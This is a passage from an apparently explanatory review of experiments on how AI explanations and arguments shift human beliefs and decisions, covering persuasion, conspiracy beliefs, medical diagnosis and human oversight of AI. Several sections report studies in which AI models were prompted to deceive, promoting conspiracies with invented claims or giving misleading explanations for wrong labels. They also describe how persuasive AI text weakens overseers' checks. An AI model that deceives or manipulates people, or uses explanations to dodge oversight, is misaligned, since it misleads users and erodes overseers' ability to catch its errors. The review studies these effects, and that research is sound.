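The obvious choice was wrong because the problem also states the length of the sprints, so the model could still get it from there after the deletion. When a trace contains the same information twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even if the answer depends on it. The test therefore shows only that the model didn't need that particular mention of the distance, not that it ignored the distance.

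But repetition doesn't explain everything. Another trace was about flocks of sheep in three cities. Most participants thought the calculation of Charleston's flock depended on an early sentence saying that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle, but a later sentence repeated this, so the early one wasn't needed. The sentence that mattered was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Both the problem and the trace had already given that number, so a reader who ignored repeated facts would also have got this question wrong.

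On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, so the low scores did not come from blind guessing. That option was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than chance, so something in Qwen3's text led them to choose the wrong sentences. Levy and colleagues take this to mean that participants shared a mistaken idea of how the model works.

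Lim and colleagues found less agreement among students. They asked the students to pick the most important step in each solution and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats.

How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A model that writes a different next sentence may still reach the same final answer, since it may only be doing the same work in another order. Both models solved all 15 of the primary-school problems in the experiment. A reader can also confirm that the sprints add up to 540 metres without knowing which sentence prompted which, consistent with Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

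Misreading a trace is more serious when the reader can't check the answer and relies on an account of how the model reached it, as may happen with traces of an AI agent's actions. The loan officer is in this position too. The officer might learn that the late payments were a clerical error, see them mentioned in the trace, and lower the AI's estimate of the risk to compensate. That correction is a mistake if the late payments had no effect on the estimate.

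## Experiments on beliefs and opinions

In some experiments, people rate how strongly they believe a claim, read an AI's argument about it, and then rate it again. Suppose someone rates the claim that a new road will cut traffic in their town at 90, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). An AI argues that the road will attract more cars, and the rating falls to 70. This person still disagrees with the AI, so a count of accepted answers would miss the 20-point change. They may still vote for the road but no longer campaign for it.

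### Moving without switching sides

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, use two measures to separate these effects. They subtract 50 from each rating, so that its sign shows which side the person is on. Let *x*₁ be the first rating and *x*₂ the second, and let *a* be +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then

switch = 1 if *x*₁ × *x*₂ < 0, and 0 otherwise

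shift = *a* × (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

In the example, the ratings become 40 and 20. Both are positive, so there is no switch, but the shift is −1 × (20 − 40) = 20 points towards the AI.

In one study, 304 people in the United States each rated 24 factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. In 21.0% of cases, people switched to the AI's side. In another 9.0%, they kept a view that the AI opposed but became less sure of it. Counting only switches would therefore have missed three in ten of the moves towards an AI that disagreed. Confident wording ("undoubtedly") moved ratings further than hedged wording, but it did not clearly make people more likely to switch.

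Some of this movement is probably noise. In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, partly because they had misread which side it was on. Everyone saw an AI response, so the experiment can't show how much ratings change when people answer twice without seeing one.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause of this effect in two further experiments.

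In one experiment with 903 people, average belief in their theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among those who discussed it with GPT-5.2. It fell by 1.4 points among those who talked with an AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale and discussed their theory, 23.1% ended below it. The rest still leaned towards the theory or were undecided.

These figures don't show how far the majority who stayed above the midpoint moved, because large changes by a minority could account for most of the average change. If everyone who crossed the midpoint lowered their rating by 50 points, that alone would lower the average by about 11 points. The other experiment offers better evidence, since 55% of the 1,058 people who had heard factual arguments and later explained their reaction had lowered their rating. In the main version of the conversation, only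 16.5% crossed the midpoint. So roughly a third or more of the participants probably became less sure of the theory without rejecting it, although ordinary drift explains some of this.

The statement participants rated often included their own evidence for the theory. Belief fell just as much (13.3 points) when the statement left that evidence out, which suggests that participants had also come to doubt the theory itself, not only a detail of their evidence.

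### What the reasons contribute

To find out which parts of the conversation mattered, Costello and colleagues changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Main version | 10.9 points |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
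| Participants think of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the main one. The AI still said that the theory was false, so this is close to a comparison between an answer with reasons and an answer without them. The comparison is imperfect because the AI used stories and appeals to sympathy instead of reasons. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The other features may matter too, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points.

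Chatbot users often read only one explanation, and a single message can have most of the effect of a full conversation. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, one message tailored to the participant's belief lowered that belief by 11.8 points, which the researchers estimate was 79% of the full conversation's effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a slightly larger advantage for conversation. Single messages had about 71% of the conversation's effect with one model and 66% with another.

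By far the largest project on the subject consisted of three experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom gave their views on political issues before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be persuasive. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values moved opinions less than the general instruction to be persuasive.

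Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, so the number itself may not be the cause. The conspiracy experiment gives some reason to doubt that it is. Conversations with shorter replies contained 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. If each claim added 0.3 points, the shorter replies would have been about 2.6 points less persuasive, but they worked at least as well as the longer ones. The AI had mainly cut friendly remarks and rhetoric, and had kept most of its evidence-based content. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount.

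The political effects also faded faster. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained, whereas the fall in conspiracy belief had not changed substantially after two months. People may remember a specific fact about an event longer than an argument about policy, especially if they keep hearing the other side of the policy debate.

### False facts and wrong explanations

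Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling models to invent information brought no significant gain in persuasion, and after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

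Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted a theory as more informative than the one that argued against it. Truth had some advantage, since very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against a theory.

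In these conversations, the AI gave its position and its reasons together. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI feedback with and without reasons. Participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false". Another saw the label followed by a reason that GPT-3 had generated. Some labels were wrong, and their reasons supported the wrong verdict.

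The published version reports 589 participants and 11,780 headline ratings. An earlier preprint reports higher numbers. The methods section of the published version also gives larger totals, which include ratings of trivia statements.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label accounts for roughly 70% of the combined effect on each kind of headline and the explanation for about 30%. The explanation's share may be smaller, because the regression appears to compare wrong feedback with correct feedback, and part of the increase could come from correct explanations moving people towards the truth.

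The paper also claims that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, but the evidence is weaker. The paper compares the size of rating changes, regardless of direction. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. If people start out mostly right, deceptive explanations will produce larger changes even when they are no more convincing.

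Bad logic made some of the deceptive explanations less effective. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. For false headlines, invalid explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones, which is about as much as explanations had added. For true headlines, there was no significant difference. Readers can evidently sometimes notice that a reason doesn't support its conclusion. This doesn't protect them against a valid argument with a false premise, which they can catch only if they know or look up the facts.

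### Arguments for and against the same answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's arguments would change judgments that most people can make without help, such as that a dropped glass will probably break. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense and selected the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

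One question is about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is a bedroom. The argument against this answer is that people in many households share a bedroom, which is true but adds no information about the person in the question.

The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows their averages over the two tests.

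| Shown with the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

People rated an answer almost a full point higher after reading an argument for it than after reading an argument against it, whether the answer was correct or wrong. They also distinguished less sharply between correct and wrong answers after reading any argument, even when they read both sides.

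The second result is less certain because the ratings without arguments come from an earlier study with different participants. Differences between the two groups may explain part of the smaller gap, and may also explain why arguments for a correct answer seemed to lower its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest instead that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

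### An unclear result on moral judgment

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether people are more likely to adopt an AI's moral judgments when it gives reasons. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Other participants first heard answers from either a group of six people secretly working for the researchers or recordings of a synthetic voice that they took to be an AI. Some heard only the AI's answers, and others also heard a sentence or two of justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the group's or AI's answers went against common moral norms.

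The paper concludes that the justifications raised conformity to about the level that the human group produced, but its own measure may show the opposite. The researchers calculated how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, which they say came from the control group. On that definition, a low score means that people answered much as they would have done alone, yet the paper treats it as high conformity. People who heard justifications scored 1.23 and people who heard bare answers scored 1.56, so the definition as written implies that the justifications lowered conformity.

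The paper's interpretation would be right if the "predicted" answers were really the AI's. The interviews fit this reading better, since people who had heard justifications described the AI as a guide, while those who had heard bare answers tended to dismiss it. The human group fits it less well. In that group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same people wrote privately, which suggests that many agreed aloud but kept their own view on paper. If the researchers scored the written answers, the group's low score of 1.12 would show independence.

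The scale is also puzzling, because each dilemma had two possible answers, and if they count as 0 and 1, the average distance can't exceed 1. The methods section defines a simpler measure, the share of the 12 dilemmas on which a participant gave the same answer as the AI, but the paper doesn't report it. The study suggests that reasons changed people's answers, but without that figure, readers can't tell whether those answers moved closer to the AI's.

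### When a changed belief is good reasoning

A shift in belief is not harmful in itself. Someone who thinks the flag in the moon-landing photographs proves a hoax should become less sure after learning that a rod along the top held it out. If they have other reasons for the belief, their confidence should fall only partly. By this standard, the conspiracy believers who lowered their ratings were reasoning well, unlike those who ignored good evidence.

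Simple deference to AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because believers who distrusted AI were persuaded too. At one standard deviation below the average level of trust, discussing the theory still lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Belief also fell further among people who scored higher on a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs, but they filled it in about 12 days after the conversation, which may by then have affected how they saw themselves.

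How far a reader should move depends on how likely the argument was to appear if the reader was right all along. Bayes's rule gives the calculation:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of this argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The person whose confidence that the new road would cut traffic fell from 90% to 70% changed the odds from 9:1 to 7:3. That is reasonable only if such an argument was about 3.9 times as likely to appear when the road will fail to cut traffic as when it will succeed. But a chatbot instructed to oppose the road will produce a fluent case against it either way, so the fluency is not evidence. The reader should respond only to facts in the text that they can check or have good grounds to trust.

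Rating a belief before and after someone reads an AI's explanation can't show whether they reasoned carefully about it. To test that, an experimenter has to vary something that would matter to a careful reader. One option is to have the AI argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others. People who reason well should be persuaded more by the arguments for true claims. Another option is to keep the conclusion the same and make the reasons better or worse, as Danry and colleagues did when they compared valid and invalid explanations.

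Experimenters can also tell people afterwards that one of the reasons was false. A careful reader's belief should then return to roughly where it would have been without that reason, but the continued influence effect predicts that it will return only part of the way. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed the rise in belief. This is encouraging, but the corrections could have lowered people's ratings by arguing strongly for the opposite view, while the original reasons still affected how people thought about the subject.

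Finally, an experimenter can test people on new cases without the AI, which shows whether they learned how to judge such cases or only what to believe about the ones they discussed. Rani and colleagues did this in their month-long study of 67 people. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, discussed the items with an AI, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

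The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 points, but people did not get better at judging news on their own. Before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items shown after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, because people missed more of the fakes.

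The lack of improvement is better established than the decline. Every participant used the AI, so tiredness or boredom with the task could also have lowered accuracy in the final session. The researchers had removed the items that the AI misjudged in testing, so participants had little reason to question its advice and could easily be right by agreeing with it. Comparing them with a group that did the same task without AI would show whether the conversations caused the decline, and adding a group that saw only the words "real" or "fake" would show whether the AI's reasons contributed.

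## Studies of professionals and everyday users

In most of the experiments described so far, participants did a short task for a small payment and knew little about the subject. Professionals could respond differently. A doctor may recognise a false statement in an AI's reasoning that a layperson would accept. But a doctor with many patients waiting may also accept the AI's argument without checking it.

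In several recent experiments, people with relevant training received AI advice with and without reasons. Surveys, interviews and comparisons of essays cover everyday use of AI, often over longer periods, but they can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of using AI in general.

### Screening health innovations

MIT Solve runs competitions for projects that address social problems. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment with 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 competition on global health equity. The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each, on whether an entry was good enough to reach the next round.

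The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, and seeing that recommendation with a written rationale.

The paper's 2025 version reported that screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, whether or not they saw an explanation. In the 2026 version, AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without an explanation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations with explanations did not improve decisions "despite inducing higher compliance".

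Most of the influence came from the recommendation itself. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business summary of the 2026 version, screeners who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Screeners who worked without the AI made the same choice as it did 54% of the time.

The rationale mattered mainly when the AI advised rejecting an entry on subjective grounds. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues on the same experiment, distinguishes objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgment. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI advised passing an entry or rejecting it on an objective criterion. When the AI advised rejection on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the advice 12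 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. If a quarter of recommendations were of this kind, the effect would raise overall agreement by only 3 points, which may be why the two overall rates look so similar.

Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability would predict this difference, because a screener can use the application to check a factual objection but not to settle whether an idea is original enough.

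The AI recommended rejecting some entries that the four benchmark experts judged to be good. Okoone reports that the AI's rationale led screeners to pass fewer weak entries but reject substantially more good ones. According to the 2026 version, the explanations discouraged overruling the AI when doing so would have helped, because screeners relied on persuasive text where they would otherwise have checked the entry themselves.

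That account of the screeners' behavior is plausible but hard to confirm. The researchers also tracked mouse movements, and found that screeners who clicked more when the AI advised rejection on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they were given a rationale. The clicks don't show whether reading closely helped these screeners find mistakes or whether they clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

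It is also uncertain whether a recommendation with a rationale led to worse decisions overall than a recommendation alone. Only one of the two conditions improved significantly on unaided screening, but that doesn't show a significant difference between them. The change in the kind of mistake is more informative. It matters a great deal in a competition because a wrongly rejected entry gets no second look, while a later round can still eliminate a weak entry that was let through.

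The benchmark is also limited because experts can be wrong about which early projects will succeed, and a screener who disagreed with them may have seen something they missed.

Expertise made little difference to the results, but expertise here meant knowing the competition well, not necessarily knowing more about health care. The 72 experts were employees, financial sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and the other 156 participants were community screeners.

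*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends, based on this experiment, that organisations withhold AI rationales when they screen ideas. This is a broad recommendation to base on one competition and one older model. The paper also suggests that rationales could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where an organisation may prefer its staff to err on the side of caution.

### Trained tutors and laypeople

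Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether tutors' responses praised students effectively. Effective praise is specific and acknowledges the student's effort, whereas "good job" does neither. GPT-4 labelled each response as effective or not, and the researchers selected responses so that its labels were right 80% of the time. Participants judged 20 responses in each condition. In one condition they saw only GPT-4's label, and in another they also saw a written reason for it.

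The table shows how often each group followed right and wrong labels. The paper reports the figures for wrong labels and overall accuracy, and the figures for right labels can be calculated from those two.

| Group and condition | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, label only | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Tutors, label and reason | 84.5% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
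| Online workers, label only | 86.6% | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Online workers, label and reason | 88.4% | 79.7% | 74.8% |

Both groups followed more labels, right and wrong, when they saw a reason, as in many of the acceptance experiments. Among tutors, the increase was larger for wrong labels (9.0 points) than for right ones (5.1 points). Their accuracy still rose slightly because right labels were four times as common, but written reasons had no statistically significant effect on accuracy across the two groups. The effect on wrong labels was significant, but each condition had only four wrong labels, so the 9-point increase amounts to about one more wrong label followed for every three tutors.

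The tutors spent an average of 10.3 seconds on each response with a written reason and 5.9 seconds on each with the label alone, so they did not skip the text.

Tutors resisted the AI more than online workers did, whether it was right or wrong, so they gained less from an AI that was usually right. However, the experiment is weak evidence of how greater knowledge affects readers, because the tutors didn't know meaningfully more than the online workers. Without AI, the tutors judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the online workers, who had just completed the same short training module.

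### Doctors and medical students

Medicine offers a better test of expertise. Studies from before AI-written explanations were common had already shown that expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported in JAMA that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased diagnostic model.

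In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how AI explanations affected 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The researchers attribute this to AI systems producing equally persuasive explanations for good and bad recommendations.

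The paper calls the result a paradox, but the average effect of explanations was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. But they made the students less accurate when the AI was wrong, which is when a doctor has to catch its mistakes.

A study of radiologists found a more favourable result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases, each with a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step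 reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. The paper concludes that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the AI's errors, but its figures on how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis only weakly support that explanation.

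| AI output | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong AI diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. The type of explanation did affect how often they followed right diagnoses, especially when the explanation was flawed. They accepted 94.0% of right diagnoses when the reasoning behind them contained errors. Some may have missed the errors, while others may have noticed them but recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan.

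The AI itself diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave little or no explanation. That one extra correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points even if nobody read the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for this in two ways. The group with step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they compared only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Most groups had about 24 radiologists, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the text.

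GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often would tend to help them. Still, radiologists who saw its reasoning accepted more of its correct diagnoses without clearly accepting more of its wrong ones, which is a better outcome than the medical students had.

The list of five diagnoses was much less successful. Radiologists usually accepted the AI's first choice when it was wrong, even though doctors routinely compare possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. This would be narrowing, but the experiment recorded only the final diagnosis, not the possibilities each radiologist considered. The format also changed which mistakes the AI made. Its first choice on the list was wrong in seven cases, and some of those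 errors may have been harder to catch.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared how primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI diagnoses lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with an AI-written one. Explanations also often made laypeople more confident in wrong answers.

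Physicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explained diagnoses and by 25.8% with unexplained ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This may be useful even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a physician who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

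Some trials of doctors don't test the effect of explanations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who received erroneous AI recommendations with physicians who received error-free ones. This comparison measures the harm from bad advice, but not whether explanations make that advice more convincing.

Medical knowledge therefore seems to offer some protection against a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer, as long as the reader can apply that knowledge. The radiologists could compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, and they had no time limit. MIT Solve's screeners worked through entries quickly, and many of the AI's objections were matters of opinion. A hurried doctor reading a plausible account of an ambiguous symptom may be in a similar position. These trials used written cases and images, so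 they can't show how often that happens with patients.

### Reasons that left decisions unchanged

Explanations don't always make people more likely to accept advice. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when the ward is expected to be overstaffed. Nurses and shift planners, who could accept or decline each suggestion, found the explanations useful, but the explanations did not significantly affect how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

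The explanations were very short, but what they did say was faithful to how the system worked. The system scores a plan by adding penalties for problems such as overstaffing and broken rules about working time. It looks for a change that lowers the total, then names the penalty that fell the most. A planner might read only "reduction of overstaffing". That phrase has little persuasive force, and a planner can check it against the schedule, which shows the number of staff on each shift.

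This makes the study a poor guide to how people respond to a chatbot's paragraph. It does suggest that people can welcome an explanation without being influenced by it. However, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that explanations made no difference, because a small study can easily miss a modest change.

The planners also wore eye-tracking glasses and described their thoughts aloud. These methods can show whether a planner who accepted a suggestion had checked the nurse's other shifts or only read the explanation.

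In the same study, showing planners a range of uncertainty around each AI forecast of staff absences and patients' care needs had a clearer effect. Planners often misread the range, and seeing it made them less confident in their decisions. Information meant to make people appropriately cautious can therefore make them cautious because they misunderstand it.

### What users say about giving up their judgment

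An experiment lasting about an hour can't show how someone's habits change over months of using AI. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long course in which teams designed and built a web application. The course encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held four focus groups.

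Some students described gradually losing control. They first let the AI make decisions about the overall design, then accepted code they could no longer evaluate. When something went wrong, they didn't understand the program they had created, so they turned to the AI again. They said they felt ashamed, frustrated and detached from their work, and one called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter".

This resembles the "cognitive surrender" that Shaw and Nave describe, but it developed over weeks. The effect may also reinforce itself. A student who accepts one design without understanding it will find the AI's next explanation harder to judge, because that explanation concerns a system the student doesn't know.

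Other students kept their judgment or regained it. They either already knew the technologies involved or realised that they didn't and set out to learn them. Some edited the AI's plans before it wrote any code, or had it work in small steps that they could test. They also asked the AI to explain its code. The explanations helped these students stay in charge, probably because they could run the code and check whether the explanations were right.

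Students said that relaxed deadlines and a lesson on working with AI had helped. They also said that unfamiliar technology, deadlines outside their control, and the expectation that they would use AI had pushed them towards surrender. Cassee and colleagues point out that new employees often face the same pressures.

These accounts are vivid but can't establish causes. The study had no group of students working without AI, and large team projects left students confused and behind schedule long before chatbots existed. The study also doesn't separate the effects of the AI's explanations from those of its code. A student may have trusted a design because the AI's explanation was persuasive, or because the design was already available and the deadline was the next day.

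Cassee and colleagues also found that their multiple-choice survey questions failed to detect the surrender that students described in their own words. Larger surveys that rely on standard questions may therefore miss part of the problem. The researchers cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students, in which those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less mental engagement with their work. It is unclear whether relying on AI reduced their engagement, since students who are less interested in a subject may hand more of it to AI.

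Conversation records held by AI companies avoid some problems of self-report because they contain what users typed. A company could count how often people question a model's reasoning, ask for evidence or point out a mistake. But the count would miss anyone who doubted an answer silently, checked it elsewhere or closed the window. It would also be hard to interpret, because a user who types "Why?" may be challenging the answer or asking to hear more of an argument they already accept.

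The records might not show whether anyone had read the reasoning either. Users of the Claude app have to open a separate section to see it, and they may prefer not to look. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, discusses a paper by Alex Chan on this subject. If only the most skeptical users read explanations, they would question the AI more often than other users even if the explanations had made them less critical. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which users see the reasoning and comparing what the two groups type next.

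### Reasons that become more alike

AI explanations can narrow the reasoning of a group as well as that of an individual. Suppose five loan officers review the same application, and each has a 40% chance of forgetting to ask about savings. If they think independently, the chance that all five forget is about 1% (0.4⁵). If they all read an AI explanation that leaves out savings, they may tend to forget together, and the chance that all five forget could be as high as 40%. The bank would then lose most of the benefit of having five reviewers, even though each officer is no more likely to forget than before.

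Studies of writing show that AI can make people's output more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He, people who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human feedback, produced essays that were more similar to one another in wording and content than those of people who wrote alone. In another experiment, people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike.

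The second result shows why narrowing can be hard to notice. Each person considers more possibilities than before, and can reasonably feel that the AI has broadened their thinking. The narrowing is visible only when someone compares different people's lists. Researchers who only counted the factors each loan officer wrote down could make the same mistake. If all the officers had added the same three factors, the researchers could still report that explanations broaden people's thinking.

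Inoshita and colleagues' own study is much larger but has less to do with thinking than its title suggests. They took 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the American electoral college and had an AI model rewrite each one under three sets of instructions, then write another 1,375 essays from scratch. Including the originals, this made 6,875 essays. GPT-5 then rated features of each essay's structure.

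The rewritten essays were better and, in some respects, more uniform. The variance in how their parts fitted together was 70–78% lower than in the originals, but the essays varied more in how many perspectives they considered. More specific instructions made the essays more varied in the depth of their arguments.

No student took part in the rewriting, so it did not change how the students thought. The study shows what happens to a collection of texts when one model edits all of them. Some convergence could also be harmless. If weak essays jump around and good ones don't, improving the weak ones will make the collection more uniform. A real class would also differ because students choose their own instructions, use different models and reject some changes.

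In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue more broadly that language models tend to reproduce common patterns in their training data, and that people absorb those patterns as they use the models, so their writing becomes more uniform. They cite evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied in style. They also suggest that step-by-step AI reasoning could discourage more intuitive or associative ways of thinking.

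The evidence that AI changes people's writing style is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their reasoning. A scientist who asks a chatbot to polish an abstract may end up with the same phrases as everyone else, while the argument remains the scientist's own. The claim about step-by-step reasoning is a hypothesis, and testing it would require evidence of how people think when they are not using AI.

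None of this research isolates the effect of explanations. People who write with AI receive wording, facts, ideas and arguments together, and any of these could make their work more alike. A direct experiment would give many people the same case and the same AI answer, but show only half the AI's reasons for it. Everyone would then write down their own reasons for accepting or rejecting the answer. If explanations narrow thinking across a population, the group that read them would produce fewer different reasons than the group that didn't, even if each person listed just as many.

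## Experiments on people overseeing AI systems

A radiologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis can look at the scan, but many people who oversee AI systems have nothing similar to check. They may have to approve a program that is too long to read in full, or an answer in a field they never studied. Often the easiest explanation to consult is one the AI wrote. If it wrongly persuades them, perhaps nobody later in the process will catch the mistake.

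Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to do so, which creates an illusion of human control. An explanation could strengthen this illusion, because an overseer who has read one may feel they have checked the AI's work.

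Checking also becomes less rewarding as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that keeping people vigilant costs sharply more as errors become rare, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of checking explains why. A check that earns an extra 10 cents when the AI is wrong one time in five, as in the earlier example, earns only half a cent when it is wrong one time in 100. To restore the incentive, an employer would have to raise the payment for a right answer from 50 cents to $10. Bastani and Cachon conclude that some organisations may rationally drop the overseer, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

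### What EU law expects of overseers

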